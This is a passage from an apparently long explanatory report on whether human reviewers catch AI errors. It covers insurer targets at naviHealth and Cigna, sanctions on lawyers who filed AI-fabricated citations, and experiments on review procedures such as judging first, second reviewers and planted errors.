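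In an August 2026 revision, Agarwal and colleagues repeated the calculation for GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer OpenAI model with web access. Sol alone classified 86.4% of a sample of 5,000 statements correctly. They predicted that accuracy would fall to 83.0% if people decided every statement with Sol's help. If people decided only the 13.9% of statements on which Sol was least certain, predicted accuracy was 86.7%, barely better than Sol alone. These predictions assume that people would respond to Sol's estimates as they did to GPT-4o's.

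Those results are a serious challenge to anyone who wants a person to approve every output. But the experiment used neutral facts and counted accepting a false statement and rejecting a true one as equally bad. An insurer that wrongly refuses a patient's care usually does more harm than one that pays for an unnecessary test. Automating the cases where the AI is confident also means that no person sees its errors in those cases, so an organisation would need another way to find out how many there are.

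### The 1% target at naviHealth

Unlike the recruiters and fact-checkers in these experiments, staff at naviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth, reportedly risked discipline for disagreeing with the AI. NaviHealth's algorithm, nH Predict, estimates how many days of care a patient will need after leaving hospital by comparing the patient with a database of about six million others. UnitedHealth used it in its Medicare Advantage plans, in which private insurers cover older and disabled Americans at government expense.

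The evidence for the target comes from internal documents that STAT, a health news site, reported on in 2023. According to InsuranceNewsNet's summary of them in *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29*, managers set clinical employees a goal of keeping patients' rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected. Wendell Potter, a former Cigna executive and prominent critic of the insurance industry, adds in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (2026) that the target was for 2023 and that staff who missed it risked discipline.

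One per cent of a 20-day stay is less than five hours. If the target applied to each patient, it left staff almost no discretion. If it was an average over many patients, an employee could extend one patient's stay only by shortening another's.

In the rule, this target is a large value of *O*. An employee who read the whole file and found that a patient needed another week would have made a better decision, but her own figures would have been better if she had not found out.

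The rest of the case against UnitedHealth consists of allegations. In November 2023 the families of two patients who had died filed the *Plaintiffs’ Class Action Complaint* (2023), which accuses the company of using AI "in place of real medical professionals" to deny care. One patient, Gene Lokken, was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare covered about 19 days of rehabilitation, according to Potter, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

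The complaint also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed these denials, and that about 90% of the appeals succeeded. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the 90% can't be used as the algorithm's error rate, although many people have since quoted it that way.

The 0.2% appeal rate is more relevant to the incentive to check. If people could trace a wrong denial only through an appeal, and patients appealed wrong denials at the same rate, the reviewer's expected gain from a check in the earlier example would fall from $1.60 to about six cents.

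UnitedHealth says it uses nH Predict as "a guide" and has denied using it for coverage determinations, according to Scripps News' *UnitedHealth sued for allegedly using AI to deny elderly patients care*. That reply is compatible with the reported target, because a company can leave the formal decision to people and still give them a strong reason to follow the algorithm's suggestions.

The courts have not yet decided who is right. A federal judge in Minnesota let part of the lawsuit proceed in February 2025, according to *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (Law360). *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* (Becker's Payer Issues) reports that on 9 March 2026 a magistrate judge granted at least part of the plaintiffs' request for documents in six of seven categories. Law360 reports that the documents include records of whether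 UnitedHealth designed the tool to override doctors' clinical judgement. These records could reveal much more about the target's purpose.

UnitedHealth filed *Defendants’ Motion to Amend* (2026) on 10 August, seeking to add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which can stop courts from awarding damages that would in effect change a price filed with a regulator. A week later, the *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) argued that the deadline for such changes had passed over a year earlier. The case was still in progress in late September. Humana, another large insurer that naviHealth served, faces a similar suit.

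### Speed targets at Cigna

Cigna scored its doctors on speed. A former company doctor said of its PXDX reviews, "We literally click and submit" (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023, *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims*).

The evidence about pressure on individual doctors comes mainly from Debby Day, a Cigna doctor whose cases were not PXDX denials. "Deny, deny, deny. That's how you hit your numbers," she said. Rucker and Armstrong report that Cigna tracked every minute its staff doctors spent deciding whether to pay, and that Day's bosses put her on a performance improvement plan.

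Cigna disputes the allegations about PXDX, and the patients' lawsuit has not reached trial. Day's account does not show that other doctors skipped checks because of the clock, and the naviHealth documents do not show how many patients lost care because of the 1% target. Measuring either effect would require comparing these staff with similar staff who had no such target.

The rule does help explain why an insurer might tolerate such targets. In the example, an error costs the employer $5,000, so the employer should want more checking, but a wrongful denial can save an insurer money. If Cigna wrongly refuses to pay for a $350 blood test and only 5% of patients appeal, as it expected for PXDX denials, it keeps an average of about $332 before the costs of handling appeals. Lawsuits, fines and lost customers could easily outweigh that saving, but they come years later, if at all. Where an employer's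 own plan pays the claims and Cigna only administers them, most of the saving goes to that employer.

A public agency has no such profit to protect, but it can still judge its staff by the number of cases they close. Spatola (2026) argues in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that productivity targets, time pressure and long experience of helpful outputs together make it rational for officials to defer to a system. The article is an opinion piece, but its argument fits the rule well, because helpful outputs lower the official's estimate of *p* and a heavy caseload raises *c*.

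### Does paying for accuracy help?

A bonus might encourage checking, but paying reviewers for each correct decision, as Agarwal and colleagues did, gives them little incentive to check when almost all outputs are right. If 98% are right, a reviewer who approves everything unread earns 98% of the available bonus. At 35 cents per correct decision, a check that catches 80% of errors would add about half a cent to her expected pay.

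For a bonus alone to cover the $3.33 cost of a check, it would have to be about $208 per correct decision, and the employer would owe it on nearly every file. Paying the reviewer $208 only for each error she catches would create the same incentive far more cheaply. She would catch an error in 1.6% of files, so the bonus would average $3.33 a file, for a check worth $80 to the employer.

An employer that pays reviewers for each error they catch needs someone to establish which outputs were wrong. If it paid for every override instead, reviewers would profit from rejecting sound outputs. One solution is to plant known errors in the files and pay reviewers for catching them.

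Experiments offer only limited evidence on whether financial incentives improve checking. The bonus in Beck and colleagues' emissions-table experiment made no meaningful difference. This may be because only the most accurate tenth of workers received it, so one extra check hardly changed anyone's chance of earning it. Many workers may also have known too little accounting to benefit from trying harder.

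The recruiters and fact-checkers also had money at stake, but everyone in each experiment worked under the same pay scheme, so neither experiment can show how people would have behaved without it. Dell'Acqua's recruiters charged an average of $40.25 an hour and could earn up to $20 more for accuracy, or about 63 cents for each of the 32 applications that counted. Even with the bonus, recruiters with the 85% AI spent much less time than those with the 75% version. Dell'Acqua suggests that stronger incentives might have done more, and Agarwal and colleagues leave how to combine pay with AI assistance to future research.

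Research from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, summarised by Spatola, offers some support for using pay to encourage checking. Explanations of an AI's answers reduced over-reliance only under certain conditions, especially when using the explanation was easier than doing the task unaided and people had a meaningful incentive to scrutinise the output. An incentive may therefore work best when a reviewer could find the error with moderate effort but had been choosing not to look.

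A bonus for catching errors would do little for a reviewer who can't find them. In Cigna's PXDX reviews, even a generous bonus for each wrong denial caught would probably have achieved very little, because the doctors had no patient records to check. In Day's reviews, the errors were visible in the files, and she was already catching them without a bonus. Her managers could have encouraged her colleagues to do the same by no longer timing them. Unlike a bonus, this would not have required anyone to work out which decisions were wrong.

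## Do penalties stop lawyers from filing unchecked AI text?

Penalties have not stopped lawyers from filing unchecked AI text, and it is unclear how much they have reduced the practice. Courts around the world have dealt with more than 2,000 cases involving material that AI made up, usually citations of nonexistent court decisions. Lawyers have kept filing such material after judges publicly fined, suspended or reported others for it.

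Court filings are a good test of individual accountability because they have almost everything that was missing from the reviews at Cigna. A lawyer has a clear duty to check what she files, and she signs it. Opposing lawyers look for weaknesses in the filing, and a judge can punish her directly. She can also easily look up a case to check that it exists.

The first famous example was *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury claim against an airline. Steven Schwartz did the research with ChatGPT, and his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief without reading the cases it cited. The airline's lawyers and the court could not find several of those cases, so the judge ordered copies. The two lawyers handed in excerpts that ChatGPT had also made up. In June 2023 the judge found that both had acted in bad faith and imposed a $5,000 penalty on them and their firm.

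### What the database counts

Most figures on unchecked AI text in court filings come from a database that Damien Charlotin, a legal scholar in Paris, started in April 2025. He finds cases through referrals, searches and automated tools, as Robert (2026) explains in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. He includes a case if the court discussed the use of AI more than in passing and found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. He also includes some cases where AI use was only alleged. A fake citation therefore enters the database only if somebody notices it, a judge writes about it and Charlotin learns of the decision.

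The total rose from 129 in about May 2025 (The Decoder, *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content*) to about 712 at the end of that year (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025). It reached 1,398 in May 2026 and 2,334 by late November.

Many of these entries involve neither a lawyer nor a penalty. Vaquill, a legal data company, analysed the 1,492 American entries in October 2026. People representing themselves accounted for 885 and lawyers for 587. The lawyers' entries rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. Only 116 of the 587 recorded a professional sanction. A separate field listed a sum of money for 158 of the 587, with a median of $3,000, but some of those sums were the other side's legal fees.

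The problem may be shrinking. Charlotin counted 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by 23 November. He attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools.

Some of the decline may reflect a delay in recording cases. Besides the 1,390 cases from 2026, the database lists 944 from earlier years, but it held only about 712 when 2025 ended. Charlotin must have added roughly a quarter of those older cases since then. If decisions from the summer of 2026 reach him as slowly, the third-quarter count could still rise to match the first quarter's.

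### Who answered for the fakes

In *Johnson v. Dunn*, a prisoner's lawsuit in Alabama, the fake citations came from Butler Snow, a firm with hundreds of lawyers that was defending the former head of the state's prisons. William Cranford drafted two motions. Matthew Reeves, a partner, added citations from ChatGPT, and Cranford signed and filed the motions. Neither man checked the citations, and neither did William Lunsford, who led their practice group and whose name was on both motions.

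In July 2025 Judge Anna Manasco publicly reprimanded three lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. She also ordered them to give her decision to their clients, opponents and judges in their other pending cases. She thought a fine would be too weak because if fines and embarrassment worked, there would not be so many of these cases. She did not punish their firm, which had warned its lawyers about AI and responded thoroughly once the errors were discovered.

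A month earlier, English judges had taken a broader view of who was responsible. One of the two cases in the High Court's *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025) involved a man challenging a council's failure to give him temporary housing. Sarah Forey, a trainee barrister, drafted and signed a legal argument that cited five nonexistent cases and misstated the law. When the council's solicitor pointed this out, Haringey Law Centre, the charity that had hired her, sent a reply she had drafted dismissing the mistakes as "cosmetic errors". A judge ordered Forey and the law centre to pay £2,000 each.

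Forey denied using AI for her research, though she said she might have relied on AI summaries in search results without realising it. The High Court thought she had either cited fake cases deliberately or used AI and lied about it, and that either would be contempt of court. It still decided not to start contempt proceedings, partly because she was so junior and partly because proceedings against her alone could not address possible failings by the people who trained and supervised her. She said nobody had checked her written work in the second half of her training, but her chambers denied supervising her inadequately. The court referred her to her regulator and asked it to examine her supervision too.

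Victor Amadigwe, the solicitor who ran the law centre, had approved the reply. The court referred him to his regulator because he had received a clear warning and had not done enough about it. But it found that the paralegal who sent the reply on his instructions was "not at fault in any way".

In the second case, a man claiming £89.4 million from two banks had researched the law himself with AI, and his solicitor relied on the results. Eighteen of the 45 citations they gave the court were to cases that did not exist. One was a made-up decision attributed to the judge handling their application. This helped persuade the High Court that the solicitor had not known the cases were fake, but the court still referred him to his regulator.

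The court said professional guidance on AI was not enough by itself. It told heads of chambers and managing partners to take practical measures, and said judges in future cases would ask whether they had.

American appeal courts have since become stricter. In *Lnu v. Blanche*, decided in June 2026, the Ninth Circuit fined lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. It also imposed a two-year certification requirement on their firm. This is probably the year's most important decision for accountability because it combined serious personal penalties with a continuing duty for the firm.

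A Georgia case, *Payne v. State*, is more worrying because bad citations made it into a court order, even though opponents and judges are supposed to catch what the signer misses. Charlotin's entry for the case lists both a prosecutor and a judge as having relied on fabricated or misrepresented cases. In May 2026 the state's supreme court threw out the trial court's order and sent the case back. The penalties included a six-month ban on appearing before the supreme court.

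### Relying on a colleague's work

Lawyers who sign a filing usually cannot excuse themselves by saying that a colleague did the research. The High Court said that lawyers must check AI research whether they did it themselves or relied on someone else's, just as they must check a trainee's work. In American federal courts, lawyers who sign a filing certify under Rule 11 that they have made a reasonable inquiry.

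Courts often give the same punishment to the lawyer who signs a filing and the colleague who worked on it. LoDuca and Schwartz shared one penalty in *Mata*, and Cranford and Reeves received the same penalties in *Johnson*. This is reasonable when both lawyers could have looked up the cases. But making several people responsible does not guarantee that any of them will check, and none of the three lawyers punished in *Johnson* did.

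In *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), a Californian insurance case, a lawyer at one firm used AI to prepare an outline. Lawyers at K&L Gates, a much larger firm, helped turn it into a brief without checking the research. Judge Michael Wilner called their conduct "deeply troubling" and ordered the two firms to pay about $31,000, but he did not penalise any lawyer individually.

A signer who had little chance to check may get some leniency. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken professional rules but fined only two of them, $3,000 each. The third, the local lawyer on the case, said he had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors.

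Relying on a respected research service is not a dependable excuse. In January 2026, a California judge refused to punish a lawyer who had taken a nonexistent case from Bloomberg Law, because the error was neither reckless nor in bad faith. In April, the Sixth Circuit considered the case of a lawyer who had used CoCounsel, an AI tool sold to law firms, and warned that the risk remains even when a trusted legal technology company provides the tool.

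### Have the penalties failed?

Manasco's argument that penalties cannot be working because there are so many cases is tempting, but a rising count does not prove it. The number of recorded cases depends on four things:

recorded cases = *N* × *u* × *h* × *r*

- *N* is the number of filings prepared with AI
- *u* is the share that lawyers file without checking
- *h* is the chance that an unchecked filing contains invented material
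- *r* is the chance that a court discusses the problem and the case reaches the database

Penalties work mainly by getting lawyers to check more often. American entries involving lawyers in Charlotin's database rose almost fifteenfold between 2024 and 2025. If the number of AI-assisted filings grew fivefold and the chance of a fake reaching the database tripled, the count would have risen that much even if lawyers checked exactly as often as before. These multiples are illustrative, but both the number of filings and the chance of a fake being recorded probably did grow. Charlotin had to find the 2024 cases in retrospect, and lawyers and judges now know to look for fakes.

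Nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepare with AI. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* estimates one documented hallucination incident for every 41,000 American cases filed since 2023. That rate is reassuring about the courts as a whole, but it doesn't measure how often lawyers who use AI file fabricated material, because most of those cases may have involved no AI and nobody checked them all for fabrications.

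Changes in the AI models may also explain some of the growth in 2025. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave eight generations of ChatGPT models the same 92 legal drafting tasks and looked up more than 8,000 of the resulting citations. The share of invented citations fell from around 25% with early models to 1.23% in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1 in late 2025. Newer models also cited more cases per document. The test did not include models released in 2026, so it does not contradict Charlotin's explanation for the recent decline.

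Lawyers can be roughly compared with people who represent themselves, who have no licence to lose and often get only a warning from the court. If the threat to lawyers' careers were working well, their share of the cases should shrink. Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, found 114 American cases involving lawyers and 160 involving people representing themselves in October 2025, a 42% share for lawyers. A year later, Vaquill's figures put it at 40%. Lawyers may have taken up AI faster than everyone else that year, which would hide some deterrence, but there is no sign of a large effect.

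Five lawyers appeared more than once in Pfefferkorn's sample, including one with four cases in 30 days. They may have filed the later documents before a court punished them for the first, so these repeats are weak evidence that lawyers make the same mistake again after being punished.

Lawyers are harder to excuse when they correct some AI errors in a brief and leave others. In *Lacey*, Wilner asked about two suspicious citations, and the lawyers removed them but refiled the brief with about six other AI errors. Masnick's *ai hallucinations* describes lawyers for an American anti-pornography group who did much the same in 2026. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer, the chair of his firm's AI subcommittee, who learned that quotations in his filing did not exist. He removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate description of the cases. The court ordered him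 to pay $2,500 but did not penalize the firm, which had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees.

All of these lawyers knew that a judge had found problems and would read the next version closely, but they still did not check it properly. They are not typical, since lawyers who corrected their briefs carefully attracted less attention. But they show that some people will not check even when they are very likely to be caught.

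Lack of time may be part of the reason. In Pfefferkorn's sample, about 90% of the firms had 25 lawyers or fewer, and half were solo practices. She points to heavy caseloads and little support. But small firms dominate the American profession, so her figures do not show that their lawyers make this mistake more often than others. Large organisations have the problem too. In November 2026 the Guardian reported that a senior prosecutor had cited an imaginary case to the High Court in England, according to *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026).

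That was more than a year after *Ayinde*. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) reports that a search of published judgments found at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other AI problems. Barrister Matthew Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) lists 100 confirmed or suspected incidents from across the UK, including 64 that mostly involve people representing themselves and only 18 that involve lawyers. The court's warning did not reach or persuade everyone, but these figures cannot show how many lawyers it made more careful.

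Most penalties have been modest. In *Fletcher v. Experian* (2026), the Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 and said she would probably have received a lighter penalty if she had been more forthcoming. The largest sum in Vaquill's count, $110,204, came from an Oregon case in which the judge found a cover-up. In New York, a lawyer who had already received case-ending sanctions had to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who exposed his fake citations, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*.

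Leniency for honest lawyers is sensible because it gets errors corrected sooner, but it also means a lawyer who admits to not checking often pays very little. In terms of the cost-benefit rule, errors are easier to trace than in insurance, but the penalty may still be small. Severe penalties for every unchecked filing might deter more lawyers, but courts have not really tried them.

### Do certification rules help?

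*How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) reports that American judges have issued more than 100 orders on AI use in court filings, ranging from bans to disclosure requirements. Florida's court rules now require filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Texas has proposed a similar rule, and California's state bar wants to add a similar requirement to lawyers' professional duties, according to *Commit or Abstain?* (2026). The Fifth Circuit considered and rejected a certification rule.

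Clio argues that lawyers need to follow the existing rules more than they need new ones. A lawyer who ignores what she already promises by signing a filing may sign a certificate just as casually. Pfefferkorn expects some lawyers to do that, though she thinks universal declarations and training might still reduce the problem. A certificate could at least remind a lawyer to check when she files, and she could not then plausibly claim she didn't know that AI invents cases.

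There seems to be no good evidence on whether penalties stop lawyers from filing unchecked AI text. Comparing the number of recorded fake citations in courts with and without a rule on AI use would be misleading, because courts with the worst problems may be the most likely to adopt a rule, and their judges may then look harder for fakes. American federal courts allow a better test, because judges in the same district often have different AI orders and usually receive cases at random. Researchers could take a random sample of filings before each judge and look up every citation. That would also show how often lawyers file invented cases that nobody catches.

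## Which review procedures catch more errors?

In laboratory tests, two people catch more errors than one if the second cannot see the first one's answer. People and an AI also do better together when people decide only the cases where the AI's confidence is low. The evidence for other procedures is weaker. Making reviewers give their own answer before they see the AI's helped in some experiments but not in others, and telling them to verify the output does very little. Planting errors in the output measures how many mistakes each reviewer catches, but it is less certain that this makes reviewers catch more.

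A lawyer can confirm in a minute that a case exists, but many AI errors are harder to spot, even for a reviewer who is trying. A good procedure therefore has to help reviewers find errors as well as make them look. Its benefits also have to outweigh its drawbacks, which are mostly the time reviewers spend and sometimes an increase in the correct outputs they wrongly reject.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

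A reviewer who sees the AI's answer first tends to look for reasons to agree with it. If she has to record her own answer beforehand, she must examine the case and then has something to compare with the AI's answer. Psychologists call this kind of requirement cognitive forcing.

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos asked 199 people to choose ingredient swaps that would make meals healthier. Some had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, while others had to wait for it or ask for it. Both groups followed fewer wrong suggestions than people who immediately got the suggestion and an explanation. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most.

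*Who Goes First?* (2022), by Fogliato and colleagues, reports an experiment with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. This procedure therefore helps when the AI is often wrong but does harm when it is usually right.

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) compared two review procedures using an AI that got steadily worse. They asked 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The participants learned beforehand that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. In the experiment, it correctly classified 90% of the first ten sounds, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten, and none of the last ten. Half the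 participants saw the AI's answer before they heard each recording. The others gave their own answer first and could then revise it.

The physicians' final answers were 81% correct in the first block of ten and 58% correct in the last. Making a judgment before seeing the AI's answer did not improve accuracy overall. In the last block, physicians who judged first got 52% right, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. With only 24 people in each group, that gap could be due to chance, but it is no sign that judging first helped.

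The group that judged first did not become measurably less accurate in its initial answers, so the damage came after they saw the AI's answer. Because the AI was always wrong in the last block and there were only two possible answers, every physician who switched to the AI's answer replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

Only six of the 48 physicians mentioned afterwards, without prompting, that the AI had become less reliable. The number rose to 18 when they were asked directly about changes in the system. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the physicians doubted themselves instead of the AI. Those who judged first lost confidence in their own initial answers faster than they lost trust in the system.

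The trial may have made judging first look worse than it is. The AI failed much faster than most real systems would, and in the last block the researchers paired each sound with a picture from a different recording. The mismatch was meant as an extra clue that something was wrong, but it may have confused people. Even so, the trial is evidence against the idea that reviewers will defend an opinion once they have formed it. Many of these physicians had little experience of heart sounds, and reviewers who doubt their own opinion are unlikely to defend it against an AI advertised as 96% accurate.

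The procedure is also slow, because the reviewer does the whole task herself and then looks at it again. If the organisation bought the AI to save her time, most of that saving disappears. But Schlicker and colleagues think the practice could preserve diagnostic skills, and it allows reminders when the reviewer and the AI disagree, like those in Liu and Wu's experiment.

### Adding a second reviewer

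On paper, a second reviewer is very effective. If each reviewer independently catches a share *d* of the errors, then *n* reviewers together catch:

share caught = 1 − (1 − *d*)ⁿ

Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, gives the example of someone who catches 70% of errors. Two such people would catch 91% between them, and three would catch 97.3%.

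The formula fails if people check less carefully because they know that someone else is checking. When several people share a duty, each may feel less obliged to act. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, and they call the resulting drop in effort social loafing. Social loafing is more likely when nobody can tell who contributed what, when a partner performs well, and when one person's work duplicates another's. Someone who checks an accurate AI's output is in at least two of these situations.

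In a follow-up to her flight simulator experiment, Skitka tested 144 students, who flew either alone or in pairs as pilot and co-pilot. Both crew members were responsible for watching the gauges and the map, but only the pilot pressed the buttons, and the co-pilot also had to solve multiplication problems. The automated aid made the same kinds of mistakes as in the earlier experiment.

On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events, or about 31%, and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Having a co-pilot made no significant difference to either figure. If two people each missed 31% of events independently, both would miss the same event only about 10% of the time. The co-pilots may have been busy with their arithmetic, but a second reviewer in an office usually has other work too.

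Skitka tried three simpler remedies in the same experiment. Neither adding the word "Verify" to each of the aid's instructions nor telling participants that they must verify them had a significant effect. Training that explained omission and commission errors, and how to avoid them, worked somewhat better. Participants who received it followed an average of 2.59 wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. But they missed just as many unannounced events, perhaps because a trained person can question a wrong instruction but has nothing to question when the aid stays silent.

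Reviewers can miss more errors after a robot has checked the work, as they can after a human colleague has. In *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023), 42 students searched pictures of circuit boards for scratches, cracks and soldering faults. Some worked alone, and others received boards that an industrial robot had supposedly inspected and marked. The robot marked every defect on the first 240 boards, then missed five on the last 80. Students who worked after the robot found an average of 3.30 of those five defects, compared with 4.23 for students who worked alone.

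Cymek and colleagues think that the students who followed the robot kept looking but paid less attention to what they saw. The pictures were blurred except for a small window that moved with the mouse, so the researchers could record where each student looked and for how long. Both groups uncovered about the same area, took about the same time, and said they felt responsible for the task. The sample was small, and the difference in defects found was only just statistically significant in what seems to have been a one-sided test.

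Even a less attentive student helped. The robot marked 91 of the 96 defects. The student's extra 3.30 defects would have brought the team's total to about 98%, provided the student left the robot's correct marks in place. Students who worked alone found about 80%.

A simple remedy for loafing is to hide the first inspector's findings from the second. Cymek tested this in two experiments with a task modelled on breast cancer screening. Each experiment had about 20 people working alone and 40 working in pairs. Second inspectors who could see their partner's marks spent less time searching than their partner had. Those who could not see the marks showed no sign of loafing. In both experiments, a pair still found more targets than one person. Pairs in which the second inspector could not see the marks also raised more false alarms than people who worked alone. Second inspectors who could see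 the marks raised fewer false alarms than their partners.

Most human review of AI resembles the version with visible marks, because the reviewer sees what the AI has concluded. To copy the blinded version, an organisation would have the reviewer judge the case without seeing the AI's answer and send any disagreement to someone else. This differs from the procedure in the heart-sound trial, where the physician could abandon a right answer after the AI contradicted it. It requires a full human judgement on every case, plus another person's time on the disagreements. That is feasible for cancer screening, where many countries already use two readers, but probably not for routine insurance claims.

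### Planting known errors

Airports routinely test their baggage screeners with threats that do not exist. Software adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. If the screener reports it, the software tells her that it was a test, and the passenger can carry on. If she lets the bag through, the software records a miss. This is called threat image projection, and it gives each screener a detection rate:

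detection rate = planted threats caught ÷ planted threats shown

The fake threats also help by making threats less rare. People often miss things that rarely appear, even when searching for them. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner reported that volunteers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. A reviewer of a very accurate AI has the same problem because errors are rare, and planting errors makes them more common.

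Planted errors also give the reviewer more reason to check. In the earlier cost-benefit example, checking was not worthwhile for her because someone traced only 5% of the errors she missed. An employer can trace every planted error. If it planted errors in another 2% of files, a penalty or lost bonus of about $110 for each one she missed would make checking worthwhile, compared with $2,000 per traced error in the original example.

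Researchers have often planted errors in AI output to see how many of them reviewers catch. Beck and colleagues planted errors in emissions figures, and Anthropic planted a dangerous command. These experiments did not test whether planting errors regularly makes reviewers more careful. The argument that it does so with AI output rests mainly on the research into rare targets and on incentives.

A detection rate is only a rough estimate unless it is based on a fair number of planted errors. If a reviewer catches 16 of 20, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%. If she catches 80 of 100, the range narrows to about 71–87%. A reviewer who checks 200 files a day, 2% of them with planted errors, would take 25 working days to see 100 such errors. An organisation can estimate a whole team's detection rate much sooner by pooling the results.

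Planted errors also have to resemble real ones. The workers in Beck's study were much better at spotting swapped digits than accounting errors, so an employer who planted only swapped digits would overestimate how many errors reviewers catch. Someone has to keep inventing realistic mistakes, and the organisation must make sure that none of them takes effect, so that a planted denial approved by a doctor, for example, never reaches a patient.

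*A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) recommends this test to any executive who claims that human oversight controls an AI system's risks. This is one commentator's opinion, but it is hard to disagree with, because an organisation that has never counted the errors its reviewers catch doesn't know whether they catch any.

### The effort of saying no

Organisations often make it harder to reject an AI's output than to accept it. The UK Home Office's Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) tool recommends which migrants' cases officials should act on next and what action to consider. The campaign group Privacy International obtained documents about the tool under freedom of information law. According to its report based on them, *Automating the hostile environment*, officials have to explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one. They also have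 longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. The group argues that this design, together with targets and backlogs, encourages officials to approve recommendations without thinking.

In the *Decision notice* (2024) from the ICO, Britain's information regulator, the Home Office gives a quite different account of its IPIC tool. It says staff "are encouraged to reject the recommendation" when the action is not appropriate, and that it sets no targets for how many they accept or reject. Accepting a recommendation does not trigger the action, because an official still has to enter it in another system. The department also checks a random sample of the tool's data and rules every year. IPIC follows rules that staff wrote and does not learn from data. In that respect it is more like Cigna's list than a modern AI model.

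The ICO accepted this description, but only to decide whether the Home Office could keep parts of the documents secret. It did not examine how carefully officials check the recommendations. In a statement published by Privacy International, people who represent affected migrants say that officials sometimes accept recommendations without giving reasons. Privacy International's *Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* asked the ICO in August 2025 to investigate the tool on data protection grounds. None of this shows how often officials approve a bad recommendation. But the extra step pushes officials in one direction, and those who skip it leave no explanation for anyone to check.

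Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, show why even a small extra effort can matter. In their model, a rational person accepts an AI's answer when:

*P*(AI) ≥ *P*(human) − effort ÷ (reward + penalty)

*P*(AI) and *P*(human) are the chances that the AI and the person would be right. The reward is what she gains from a right answer, and the penalty is what she loses from a wrong one. Suppose each is worth $1 to her and working out her own answer takes 20 cents' worth of effort. The last term is then 0.1, so someone who would be right 85% of the time accepts an AI's answer that is only 76% likely to be right. The model includes only the effort of solving the case, but having to write an explanation would make disagreeing even less attractive.

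One experiment tested whether bonuses could offset the effort of checking an AI's answers. It asked 180 people to identify up to 30 distorted images, either by accepting the AI's answer or by working out their own. One group earned a bonus for every correct answer they worked out themselves, which led some people to pursue the bonus at the expense of accuracy. Another group earned a bonus only on images where the AI was unsure, which reduced over-reliance and improved the results. It therefore seems more useful to encourage disagreement where the AI is most likely to be wrong than to encourage it everywhere.

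Reviewers who must give a written reason can still override often. Kentucky's judges had to give one to depart from a bail recommendation, and they still departed in about half of cases. Employers also have good grounds to ask for reasons, because they show where the AI fails and may discourage careless overrides. Having to supply the right figure seems to have discouraged them in Beck's experiment.

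Asking reviewers to give reasons for acceptances as well as rejections would balance the effort. If each reason took 30 seconds to write, a reviewer who accepted 200 recommendations a day would spend 100 minutes explaining acceptances, and many of the reasons would soon become copied phrases. Asking for reasons on a random tenth of acceptances would take ten minutes. Reviewers would not know which acceptances they had to explain until after they had decided, so they would have some incentive to read every recommendation. For IPIC, the Home Office could also give officials as much time to change an acceptance as to change a rejection, which would cost almost nothing.

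### Fewer cases for each reviewer

A caseload limit protects the time that every other review procedure needs. American laboratories have had one for decades. Federal rules let a technician examine at most 100 cervical smear slides in 24 hours, and examining that many must take at least eight hours, an average of 4.8 minutes per slide. The laboratory must also re-examine at least 10% of the cases she judges negative. This check is important because a technician could still rush through 100 slides and sit idle for the rest of the eight hours.

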